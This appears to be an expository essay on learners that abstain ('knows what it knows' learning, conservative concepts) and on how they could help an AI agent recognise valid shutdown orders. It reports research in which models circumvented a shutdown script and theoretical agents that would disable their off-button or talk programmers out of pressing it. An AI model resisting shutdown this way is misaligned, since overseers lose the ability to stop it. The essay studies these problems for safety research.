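# Learners that admit ignorance, and whether they can flag states outside an agent's shutdown concept

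## The shutdown concept and the states it was not trained on

Most machine-learning classifiers label every input, however strange. A smaller group of methods can also answer "I don't know", and for some of them there are proofs about how often the learner will give that answer and how often its labels will be wrong. AI safety researchers care about these methods because AI agents act on rules they learned from examples, such as a rule for deciding whether somebody has ordered the agent to shut down, and often apply them in situations the examples did not cover.

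That rule is the agent's shutdown concept. A bad shutdown concept does damage even in an agent with no incentive to resist. The agent may continue after someone with the right to stop it tells it to stop (a missed order), or stop when nobody with that right has told it to (a false order). Most formal work on shutdown sets this problem aside because it grew out of a different worry.

### The shutdown problem

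Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off. Their agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the action with the highest average score on some numerical goal, weighting each outcome by its probability. Nearly any goal is easier to reach while the agent is still running, so such an agent has a reason to disable its shutdown button or talk its programmers out of pressing it. The agent could be rewarded for shutting down when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues proved that it will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward is too small, and to cause the press if the reward is too large. They wanted an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only machines that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.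 None of the designs they examined met all of these requirements.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, keeps the core of this (obey the button, don't interfere with it, and otherwise pursue goals competently) and proves theorems for a wider class of agents. One theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to control the button later. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such results need substantial further assumptions before they support fears of an existential catastrophe, but he too works with an agent that should shut down on request.

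### Where the order comes from

In all of this work the order itself is a given. In the model of Soares and colleagues the agent acts, receives one observation *o* from a finite set O, and acts again. The modeller fixes in advance a subset Press ⊂ O of observations that count as a press, and the agent's utility function splits on that subset:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o ∉ Press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o ∈ Press

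Here a₁ and a₂ are the two actions, U_N scores ordinary work, U_S scores shutting down, and f(a₁) is a correction that makes the two cases equally attractive on average. The agent never has to work out whether an observation belongs in Press. If it drew the boundary of Press in the wrong place, the correction would be balancing around the wrong event. Thornley's model is similar. Once the agent has decided whether to meddle with the button, only two states can follow. Either the button is pressed and the agent is off, or the button is unpressed and the agent is running. The model has no state in which something has happened to the button and the agent can't tell what.

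This is a fair simplification in a paper about incentives, and Soares and colleagues are open about studying a toy model. They also point out that it is difficult to define what shutting down involves. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery at once. But that difficulty concerns how to carry out a shutdown order, which the agent must first recognise.

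Holtman (2019) built on the same foundations, with an agent that provably meets six formal requirements, five of them from the 2015 paper. In a later forum discussion, a critic objected that this is corrigibility in a very narrow sense. The critic argued that it assumes a known environment and an agent whose categories the designers already know, so that they can identify the event "button pressed" in the agent's world model (its internal representation of the state of the world and what causes what). The critic wrote that nobody knows how to identify that event robustly.

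The paper's author called this misleading, arguing that engineers routinely pick out simple binary signals such as stop buttons, in learned models as well as hand-written ones. They get high reliability by testing the agent in the conditions it will meet and then keeping it in those conditions. The critic replied that a binary signal does not distinguish a human pressing the button from a rock falling on it. The author answered that the agent should stop in both cases, and that an occasional accidental stop is a better risk than relying on a learned detector to tell humans from rocks in an emergency.

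This is sensible engineering, and it may be enough for a machine in a fenced-off factory. But it settles the matter by defining a button press as an order, so the agent will obey some false orders. In most settings, obeying a false order is probably a less serious mistake than ignoring a real one. The design does not help an operator (the human entitled to order shutdown) who cannot reach the button and has to use another channel.

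Agents built on language models often have no shutdown button. Thorstad replaces the button with a "shutdown request", which may arrive by any route. *ShutdownMod* (2026) replays recorded agent runs to test how agents respond to shutdown requests at different points in a task. One motive for the replays is that fixed test scenarios can leak into training data, and the results then show little about how a model behaves in states it was not trained on.

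An experiment that Thorstad reviews suggests that the wording of an order can strongly affect whether models comply. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next call for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models in the study (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced that rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. DeepMind's interpretability team then told three leading models *how* to comply, by continuing to call for the next task, and the resistance disappeared. So part of the apparent resistance was probably confusion about what the order required. This is only indirect evidence about recognition, since the experimenters announced the shutdown in plain words and no model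 had to infer the order.

### Order, no order, or ⊥

Recognition is a classification problem. The agent meets a state of the world, which it describes by some set of features. The state has a true label, "order" or "no order", and the operator can supply it. The learner returns "order", "no order" or ⊥, the usual symbol for "I don't know". To return ⊥ is to abstain. (What the agent should do next, and whether it might gain by dodging the question, is a separate problem.)

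A very small example already shows the difficulty. Each state has three features with value 0 or 1:

- B: the button is down.
- M: a signed stop message has arrived.
- V: an authorised operator confirms the order.

In training the agent sees only two kinds of state. Either all three features are 0 and the label is "no order", or all three are 1 and the label is "order". Drills would produce data like this if the operator always pressed the button, sent the message and confirmed. The learner considers five rules: B, M, V, "B and M" and "B or M". Rule B returns "order" exactly when B = 1, and the other rules work the same way. The true rule is V. The table writes each state as three digits, which give the values of B, M and V in that sequence. The descriptions in its second column are only illustrations.

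| State | What it might be | B | M | V (true) | B and M | B or M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | ordinary operation (seen in training) | no order | no order | no order | no order | no order |
| 001 | operator gives the order in person; button and network are both dead | no order | no order | order | no order | no order |
| 010 | someone replays an old stop message | no order | order | no order | no order | order |
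| 011 | operator orders shutdown remotely | no order | order | order | no order | order |
| 100 | a rock on the button | order | no order | no order | no order | order |
| 101 | operator presses the button while the network is down | order | no order | order | no order | order |
| 110 | an intruder at the button with a stolen signing key | order | order | no order | order | order |
| 111 | a full drill (seen in training) | order | order | order | order | order |

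The rules agree only in 000 and 111. A learner that settled the six new states by majority vote would get four right. It would fail in 001 and 110, which are arguably the two most important states. In 001, four of the five rules return "no order" even though the operator has just given one. In 110, four of the five would have the agent obey the intruder.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules the learner can consider, here the five in the table. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that fit every label seen so far. For a class H and labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), it is {h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i}. All five rules fit the labels of the two training states, so the version space is still the entire class, and a thousand more drills of the same sort would not remove any of them.

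*Realizability* is the assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. If it holds and the operator's labels are correct, no label can eliminate the true rule from the version space, so whenever the surviving rules all agree, their answer is right. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning relies on this fact. If V is removed from the hypothesis class, however, the other four rules all wrongly return "no order" in state 001.

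A learner that considers every possible rule, and favours none beforehand, learns nothing about new states. Three binary features give eight states, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The two training labels cut that to 2⁶ = 64, and in each of the six unseen states exactly half of the 64 return "order". To generalise, a learner has to exclude some rules or favour some over others beforehand, and that restriction may be wrong.

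*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs met in use and those met in training. In the example it is extreme, since training covers only two states and the agent may meet any of eight in use. *Ontological shift* is a change in the variables or categories the agent uses to describe the world. Suppose that after an upgrade the agent tracks only voltages on several lines and no longer represents the button as one thing that is up or down. B is then missing from the agent's description, rather than taking a surprising value, so a rule written in terms of B no longer has a defined output.

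### Three reasons for doubt

An agent might have reason to return ⊥ because several rules fit its examples, because the state is unlike any it has encountered, or because its operators have no settled answer. These cases need different remedies, and a method that detects one can miss another.

#### The examples fit several rules

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes the research problem of inductive ambiguity identification, which is how to train a system to notice and report that its training data leave the label of a new case badly under-determined. The paper introduces the problem with a well-known parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks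 on a cloudy one, and it has learned to measure brightness.

The tank story is only a parable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades, which contradict one another on the tanks, the weather and how the error was discovered, and traces none of them to a primary source. The story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. The essay concludes that dataset bias of this kind is real but that the story exaggerates it. The logical point still holds: "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" fit the photographs equally well, just as V and B fit the drills equally well.

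Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes noticing that there is more than one plausible idea of what a boundary is about from the more familiar task of finding exactly where the boundary lies. If the tank classifier has settled on brightness and can now question its user, it might generate random pixels at intermediate levels of brightness and ask about those. The user, unaware of what is being tested, would label them all "not tanks", and the classifier would learn a precise threshold on the wrong quantity. Similarly, a shutdown learner that has settled on B could use every question to find out how far down the button has to go.

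Bayesian classifiers, which keep a probability for each rule, do better here in principle. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a classifier can become uncertain in the right places if it has the right variables, such as one for how much light levels matter to the label. They add that getting the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

#### The state is unlike past states

In the B, M, V example, novelty and ambiguity coincide because the rules disagree on every state outside the training data. If the agent also recorded the temperature of its server room, a normal order (111) could arrive on a day ten degrees hotter than any in the training data. That state would be new, but all five rules would still return "order", so a detector of unusual inputs would raise an alarm while a check for disagreement would not. Whether the alarm is warranted depends on whether temperature could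 affect the validity of an order, a possibility the five rules cannot represent.

A state can also become common without the agent learning how to classify it. A misconfigured server might send a signed stop message every night, filling the logs with thousands of instances of 010 that nobody labels. Those states would no longer be unusual, but the agent would still have no basis for choosing between M and V.

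People can also create novel inputs on purpose. Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviets learn about the tank classifier and start to disguise their tanks as American ones, much as spammers rewrite their messages once they see how a filter works. Guarantees that assume inputs in use resemble those in training then no longer hold. Similarly, anyone who wants to halt an agent without authority, or to keep it running against orders, has reason to search for states in which its shutdown concept is wrong.

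#### The operators have no settled answer

So far every state has had a true label, even where the learner could not know it. It is doubtful that this holds for real shutdown orders. The feature V stands for "an authorised operator confirms", and there is little law on who is authorised. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez notes that such provisions are rarely detailed enough to determine who may use it, when, or what counts as a safe state afterwards.

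He opens with a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone while contesting the directive, whose legal basis the government had not stated. If an agent running on one of those models had received the government's notice directly, with nothing yet from the company, lawyers could have argued for months over whether the notice was a valid order to shut down, and so over the value of V in that state.

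More training data would not help such an agent, because there is not yet a correct label for a state like this one. If the agent returns ⊥ and asks, somebody will presumably answer, but a different member of staff might have answered differently. The learner cannot detect this and will treat the answer as correct. A proof that bounds the number of missed orders assumes that each state either contains a valid order or does not. That assumption fails here until someone decides who has the authority to stop the agent.

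## Answering only when every remaining hypothesis agrees: KWIK learning

If the operators have a settled answer for every state and the true rule is in the hypothesis class, a learner can avoid mistakes entirely. It gives a label only when every rule in its version space returns that label, and returns ⊥ otherwise. A learner this strict might never stop asking for labels. KWIK learning studies learners that are this strict but return ⊥ only a bounded number of times.

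Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, developed KWIK learning for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions. Some reinforcement learning algorithms already tracked how much they had learned. Rmax, for example, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, treats an estimate as known only after enough trials, and steers the agent towards whatever is still unknown. Li and colleagues turned this tracking into a standard that any learner can meet or fail.

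### The protocol

There is a set of inputs X, a set of outputs Y, and a hypothesis class H of functions from X to Y. An answer may be off by at most ε, and the whole run may fail with probability at most δ. The learner knows H, ε and δ. So does an adversary, who secretly picks a target function h* from H. The run then repeats these steps for as long as the adversary likes:

1. The adversary picks any input x and shows it to the learner.
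2. The learner returns either an output ŷ or ⊥.
3. If it returned an output, that output must satisfy |ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε. A single answer outside this range makes the entire run a failure.
4. If it returned ⊥, it receives a label for x. The label is h*(x) itself or, in harder versions, a noisy observation of it.

The learner may return ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times over a run. This number is the KWIK bound, and ideally it grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

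For a shutdown concept, the inputs are states, the outputs are "order" and "no order", and the run covers the whole time the agent operates. The operator supplies the label in step 4. If the operator never mislabels a state, ε and δ are no longer needed, and the guarantee is that the learner never returns a wrong label and asks at most B questions.

The learner gets a label only when it abstains, so it is never told whether its answers are right. The theory doesn't need this feedback, because a successful learner's answers are always right. But a learner built on a false assumption could keep making the same mistake without finding out.

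A KWIK learner can only ask about a state that has actually come up, whereas an ordinary active learner chooses its questions. jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, warns that an active learner may end up asking "weird" questions that teach it little. The tank classifier that asks about random pixels is an example.

### The enumeration algorithm

The simplest KWIK learner memorises labels. It returns ⊥ the first time it receives each input, stores the label, and repeats that label on later visits. It returns ⊥ at most |X| times, where |X| is the number of possible inputs: 8 for states with three binary features and over a million for states with twenty.

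The enumeration algorithm can generalise. It works for any finite H, provided the labels are free of noise:

1. Keep a version space H′, which at the start is all of H.
2. When an input x arrives, compute h(x) for every h in H′.
3. If all the results are the same, return that result.
4. If they differ, return ⊥, receive the label y, and delete every h in H′ for which h(x) ≠ y.

It makes no mistakes because, as in the previous section, correct labels never eliminate the true rule, here h*.

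The algorithm returns ⊥ only when at least two hypotheses in H′ disagree about x. Whatever the label is, at least one of them is wrong, so each ⊥ shrinks H′ by at least one. H′ starts with |H| members and always keeps h*, so the algorithm can return ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, which proves the bound.

Li and colleagues use a bar with n regular patrons to show how enumeration improves on memorising. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another particular patron is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict whether tonight's group will fight. With 20 patrons there are 1,048,576 possible groups to memorise, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 379 questions.

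In the B, M, V example, all five rules are still in the version space after the drills. The operator then presses the button while the network is down, which is state 101. B, V and "B or M" return "order", while M and "B and M" return "no order", so the learner returns ⊥. The operator answers "order", which eliminates M and "B and M". Next, a rock lands on the button, which is state 100. B and "B or M" return "order" and V returns "no order", so the learner returns ⊥ again. The operator answers "no order", and only V remains. The learner asked two questions, within the bound of 5 − 1 = 4.

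From then on the learner is right about every state, including two that majority voting got wrong: 001, where the operator gives the order in person, and 110, where the intruder has a stolen key.

The states could have come in a less helpful sequence. Suppose the learner first meets the replayed stop message (010) and then the rock (100), and the operator labels both "no order". V and "B and M" are still in the version space. If the next new state is 001, the learner returns ⊥ for a third time, while the operator is standing in front of the machine telling it to stop. The learner hasn't missed an order, and the proof still holds. But the KWIK bound limits only how many questions the learner asks, not when it asks them, so an agent might run for ten years before it meets the state that makes it ask.

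With these five rules, no sequence of states can force the learner to ask more than three questions, one fewer than the bound of |H| − 1. Li and colleagues left open the problem of finding a "dimension" of a hypothesis class that would yield KWIK bounds. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) supplied one for binary labels in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. They represent the adversary's strategy as a tree, with an input at each branching point and a label on each branch. When the learner may make no mistakes, their dimension is the most ⊥s the adversary can force while at least one hypothesis still fits all the labels. It is 3 for the five rules. They also give an algorithm that achieves this number for any class, even an infinite one, and show that no deterministic learner has a better worst case.

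### Why it does not matter where the inputs come from

The better-known standard in learning theory is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"). A PAC learner studies labelled inputs drawn from a fixed distribution and should then probably make few errors when labelling new inputs from the same distribution. A learner that settled on rule B after the drills would do perfectly by this standard, because the drills contain only 000 and 111 and B is right in both. The PAC guarantee doesn't cover states the drills never produce.

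Mistake-bound learning doesn't assume a fixed distribution. An adversary picks the inputs, and the learner must label every one and is told when it is wrong. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes. Majority voting over the five rules makes at most two, because each wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. But the learner gives no warning before a wrong answer, and one of its mistakes may be in 001.

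KWIK learning allows adversarial inputs, as the mistake-bound model does, but forbids mistakes. Its proofs assume nothing about how inputs arise. The argument for enumeration, for example, does not depend on how likely x is or whether it resembles earlier inputs. The result therefore holds for every sequence, including one that an attacker designs after reading the learner's code. It also holds when the agent's own behaviour determines which states it will meet. This is the usual situation in reinforcement learning, and it is why Li and colleagues wanted such a standard.

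So distribution shift, which voids a PAC guarantee, does not affect this one. This guarantee depends entirely on the hypothesis class and the labels. If h* is missing from H, the limit on questions should still hold, but the answers can be wrong. Szita and Szepesvári's *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) tries to address this problem. A KWIK learner asks only when its rules disagree, so the unusually hot day in the server room would not make it ask.

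### Linear rules and noisy labels

Some infinite hypothesis classes are easy to KWIK-learn. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly travels from one point to another by any of three routes. The agent knows a vector of three numbers for each stretch of road. The cost of the stretch is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector w, which the agent doesn't know. On its first trip the agent takes the middle route and learns that a stretch described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1.

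An ordinary regression might now produce the estimate w = [1, 1, 1], which fits both observations. By that estimate the three routes cost 14, 13 and 14, so the agent always takes the middle route and never finds out that the top route costs only 12.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the observations determine, even if w is still unknown. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. But no combination of the two observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], a stretch on the top route, so the learner outputs ⊥ for that stretch. In general, if a new input x is a weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ of past inputs, its output is the same weighted sum of their outputs, so the learner can return it with certainty. Otherwise x lies outside the span of the past inputs, and the learner asks for its output. Each question adds one independent direction to the span, and d-dimensional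 space has only d of those, so the learner needs at most d questions even though there are infinitely many candidate weight vectors.

This method depends on labels that are exact numbers. Operators give yes-or-no labels, and they may contradict themselves or one another. When they do, a single label can no longer rule out a hypothesis.

In the simplest noisy case one state keeps recurring, and the learner has to estimate p, the probability that the operator's label for it is "order". Li and colleagues treat this as learning the bias of a coin. The learner returns ⊥ T times and takes the average of the labels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability that this average is off by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2Tε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

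T = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)

To get within 0.1 of p with 95% confidence, the learner has to ask about this one state 185 times. If it treats each of the eight states in the B, M, V example as a separate coin, it may need about 2,300 questions for 95% confidence in all eight estimates together, whereas the noise-free learner needed two. Noise also raises the bound for linear functions, from d to roughly d³/ε⁴.

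The learner also ends up with a probability, which is less useful than a label. If its operators would call a state an order 60% of the time, it will correctly return a value close to 0.6, and somebody still has to decide whether an agent should stop at that probability.

A learner can use the same test for agreement when its hypotheses return probabilities. jessicat describes a learner with 100 experts that each predict how a human will answer a question. The learner gives an answer if the predictions of all the experts that have done well so far are within ε of one another. Otherwise it returns ⊥, gets the human's answer, and lowers the scores of the experts that predicted badly.

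### What it costs never to guess

Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing whenever it would have returned ⊥, but converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can make the bound much larger.

Suppose an order is valid only if it carries one particular code of n binary digits, and the learner doesn't know the code. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses a class of this form as its example of a problem that is trivial for a learner that may guess but impractical for a KWIK learner. The learner that may guess returns "no order" every time, and its first mistake reveals the code. A KWIK learner can't rule out a new code until somebody labels it, so it may have to return ⊥ for 2ⁿ − 1 wrong codes in a row, which is 1,048,575 codes when n is 20.

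Conjunctions may seem a less contrived example than the drill code, where one drill with the right code would end the search at once. A conjunction returns "order" when every feature on some list has the value 1, and the learner doesn't know which of the n features are on the list. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that guesses "not an order" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. With 20 features, that is at most 21 mistakes compared with roughly a thousand abstentions.

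The adversary can force many questions by showing states in which exactly half of the features are 1, a different half each time, and labeling them all "no order". In each of these states, the rule that lists exactly the features that are 1 returns "order", and the rule that lists all n features returns "no order". No earlier label has eliminated either rule, so the learner has to return ⊥. With 20 features there are 184,756 such states, so the learner may have to ask far more than a thousand questions. A drill with every feature switched on does not help, because all of these rules return "order" there.

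A KWIK learner may have to ask many questions even when the rule has only one unknown number. Suppose the button counts as pressed once it is far enough down, and there are 1,000 candidate depths. An adversary who starts with the button at the top and lowers it one step at a time can force 999 questions, because each label eliminates only one candidate. A learner that guesses by majority vote of the remaining candidates makes at most nine mistakes.

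These comparisons, which favor guessing, treat all mistakes as equally bad. With the code and with conjunctions, the guessing learner achieves its small bound on mistakes by answering "no order" whenever it is unsure, so every mistake it makes is a missed order. With the secret code, its one mistake is to ignore the first valid order it receives.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues study the range between the two models by allowing the learner k mistakes and asking how many fewer ⊥s it then needs. Their learner receives the true label after every round, whether or not it abstained, which is more information than the KWIK protocol gives.

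For k = 1, the learner takes a vote among the rules in its version space. If the minority has fewer than √|H| rules, the learner predicts with the majority. Otherwise it returns ⊥. Each ⊥ before the first mistake eliminates at least √|H| rules, so there are at most √|H| of them. When the learner makes its mistake, only the minority survives, which is fewer than √|H| rules. The learner then switches to enumeration and returns ⊥ fewer than √|H| more times, so the total stays below 2√|H|. Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers this bound to about √(2|H|).

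With k mistakes allowed, the bound on questions is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses, enumeration may need 999,999 questions. Allowing one mistake reduces this to about 1,400, two mistakes to 300, and five mistakes to 60.

Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is a version of the egg-drop puzzle, in which you want to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up one floor at a time, because you can learn nothing more once it breaks. With a second egg, you can skip floors.

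In *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a survey of this literature, Balsubramani (2015) calls the ban on mistakes rather extreme and expects most applications to accept a few errors in exchange for a far more useful classifier. That sounds right for sorting insurance claims but is much less clear for a shutdown concept, as the five rules show. Here √5 is about 2.2, and the minority has only one or two rules in each of the six unseen states, so a learner with one permitted mistake will guess in whichever new state it meets first. If that state is 001, four rules outvote V and the learner returns "no order" to an operator who has just told it to stop, which is the one mistake its bound permits. The theorem also lets the adversary choose when the mistake happens, and a missed order does the most harm when the operator has an urgent reason to give it.

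Some forms of shutdown concept allow a better trade-off. Suppose orders can arrive over n channels, and an order is valid if it comes over at least one authorised channel, but the learner doesn't know which channels are authorised. Rules like this are called *monotone disjunctions*, and Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for learning them. It sorts the channels into authorised, unauthorised and undecided, starting with all of them undecided.

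- If an authorised channel is active, it returns "order".
- If no channel is active except unauthorised ones, it returns "no order".
- If the active channels include no authorised one and exactly one undecided one, it returns ⊥, and the label shows which list that channel belongs on.
- If they include no authorised one and two or more undecided ones, it guesses "order". If the guess is wrong, none of those channels is authorised, and it strikes them all off together.

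Each question settles one channel and each mistake settles at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes returns ⊥ at most n − 2M times. With 20 channels, four mistakes would leave at most 12 questions. The algorithm returns "no order" only when that is certain. If the true rule really is a monotone disjunction, every mistake is therefore a false order, which is usually the less serious kind. In the B, M, V example, this learner would obey the intruder in 110 the first time. On first meeting 001 it would return ⊥, and it would never tell a real operator that there was no order. (A variant limits the mistakes to n/3, at the price of more questions, and errs on the same side.)

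### Unanimous prediction on real data

Few people have tried the strict version of the rule on anything but toy problems. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes an early attempt, a system that translates English questions into database queries. It returns a query only if every mapping that fits the training data produces that query. A KWIK learner decides when to answer in the same way, but it doesn't get all its labelled examples at the start, as this system does.

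They also prove that no system could answer more often without risking a mistake. If two mappings that fit the data disagree about an input, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

The training examples pair whole questions with whole queries, without showing which word goes with which part. Khani and colleagues assume that each word always contributes the same symbols to the query and that the contributions add up. This makes the problem linear, much like the road costs. Someone who has seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" can compute the query for "area of Ohio" by taking the second, subtracting the first and adding the third. Infinitely many mappings may fit the data, but the system can check whether they all agree by drawing two of them in a suitably random way and comparing their outputs. With probability 1, the two agree only if all of them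 do.

The test used GeoQuery, a standard collection of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system made no errors. It recovered the right set of symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and returned "don't know" for the rest. The best conventional system of the time answered far more, with precision and recall both at 91.1%, but could not guarantee that any particular answer was correct.

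Khani and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions were false for these data. For example, "largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city, so they used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. It is encouraging that precision held up despite the false assumptions. Still, 59% of 280 is only about 165 complete queries, and a system with a true error rate of nearly 2% could produce that many without an error. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions.

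Khani and colleagues tested the system more harshly on artificial data, although these data satisfied the method's assumptions by construction. They trained it on many different subsets of the examples, to imitate an opponent who controls which examples it learns from. Precision stayed at 100% throughout, and only the number of answers fell. They compared the system with an ordinary least-squares estimate that abstained when its confidence was low. On its worst subset, this estimate made errors at every confidence threshold they tried.

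The method can also handle a limited number of wrong labels, which matters if operators sometimes make mistakes. The system keeps every mapping that contradicts at most a fixed number of training labels. Because more mappings remain, they all agree less often and the system abstains more, but its answers are still certain to be correct as long as the actual number of errors is within the limit.

### The proposal to use KWIK learning for AI safety

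In the same year, Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed KWIK learning as a way to detect ambiguous training data. They wanted guarantees that would seem excessive in most of machine learning, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they cited KWIK as a precedent. They contrasted it with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels that contains the true label about 95% of the time. They considered 95% too low when a single error could be a disaster.

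Their example returns to the tank classifier. Its hypothesis class includes one hypothesis that the user cares about the type of tank and another that the user cares about brightness. When the system receives a bright picture of an American tank, the two hypotheses disagree, so it returns ⊥ and a human supplies the label. This is the behaviour they wanted, but somebody had to put the "type of tank" hypothesis into the class beforehand.

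Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the method was far from practical use. Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules and linear functions of a few variables, and jessicat likewise reports that going beyond these is hard. The difficulty is partly computational, because enumeration has to track every surviving rule, which, as Balsubramani notes, can take exponential memory. Taylor and colleagues hoped for variants that could handle hypothesis classes as rich as neural networks, and expected that these would need different statistical assumptions.

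A faster computer would not be enough, because the hypotheses in a rich class also rarely all agree. The learner that considers all 256 possible rules for B, M and V is certain to include the true one, but the rules that fit the drills split evenly on every unseen state. It can therefore only memorise answers, and has to ask about each new state once.

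## Drawing the concept's boundary close to known examples

A KWIK learner labels a new state whenever its surviving rules agree, even if the state barely resembles the training data. A more cautious learner would label only states close to its examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the MIRI proposal, develops this idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an Arbital article on giving tasks to powerful AI systems. A conservative concept boundary is a simple rule for a concept that includes as few things as possible.

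### Simple as well as narrow

In Yudkowsky's example, a user has some set of numbers in mind and answers questions about seven of them. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit:

- all odd numbers
- odd numbers from 3 to 19
- prime numbers from 3 to 19
- only 3, 5, 13 and 19

A learner that prefers simple rules will pick the first rule and so accept −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except that they are odd. The second rule is almost as simple and accepts only nine numbers. The third accepts seven, because it leaves out 9 and 15. The last rule is the narrowest, but it only lists the known examples, so a learner that uses it can never recognise a new instance.

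Yudkowsky wants a rule that is broader than the exact examples but narrower than the simplest rule that fits them. He illustrates this with an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If it accepts only the five exact arrangements of molecules it has seen, it can't make a sixth burrito. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it may make a poisonous burrito. Its trainers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. He hopes the narrower rule would exclude all three because none of the good burritos contained them, so nobody would have to think of every poison in advance.

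Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem with screwdrivers. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might make extremely small screwdrivers, since they are cheap to make and the simplest description of a screwdriver may not include size. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. A narrow rule keeps every variable near its values in the examples, including variables that nobody knew were important.

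Taylor and colleagues are not sure that conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning that "neither as simple nor as small as possible" may not pick out a single kind of concept. The number example supports this doubt, because the user's seven answers give no reason to prefer the odd numbers from 3 to 19 over the primes from 3 to 19. A designer has to decide how much extra complexity a narrower rule is worth.

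### Unambiguously positive instances

Taylor and colleagues also suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. Learning theory has a precise version of this. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study learners that receive only positive examples. They treat each rule h as the set of points it accepts. The *closure* of a set S of positive examples is the set of points that every rule in the version space accepts:

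closure(S) = ⋂ h, over all h in the version space

If the hypothesis class contains the true rule, the closure lies inside that rule, so it contains no false positives, but it may leave out many true positives. If the rules are axis-aligned rectangles, for example, the closure is the smallest such rectangle that contains all the examples.

This definition doesn't require deciding how to trade simplicity against narrowness, but it depends on the hypothesis class. In the B, M, V example, the only state that all five rules accept after the drills is 111. The closure is therefore "B and M and V", which is not one of the five, so a learner that must choose from the five can't be this narrow. The smallest of the five is "B and M", which accepts two states, but one of them is 110, the intruder with the stolen key. V rejects 110 but accepts 001, which "B and M" rejects, so neither rule's set of accepted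 states contains the other's.

Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, call a rule *least consistent* if it fits the labels and every other rule that fits them accepts everything it accepts. They restate a theorem that a learner that must choose a rule from the class can succeed without false positives only if a least consistent rule always exists and the class is not too rich, as measured by its VC dimension. A least consistent rule always exists for the rectangles, but not for the five shutdown rules. So whether there is a single narrowest rule depends on the class, which answers part of the doubt about natural kinds.

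Choosing a rule at random doesn't solve the problem here. Ben-David and colleagues show that random choice can help for some classes, if the learner can spread its choice over enough rules that each point outside the closure is rarely accepted. But V is the only one of the five rules that accepts 001 and the only one that rejects 110. If the learner picks V with probability v, it accepts 001 with probability v and 110 with probability 1 − v, so one of these probabilities is at least a half.

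### Which side to draw narrowly

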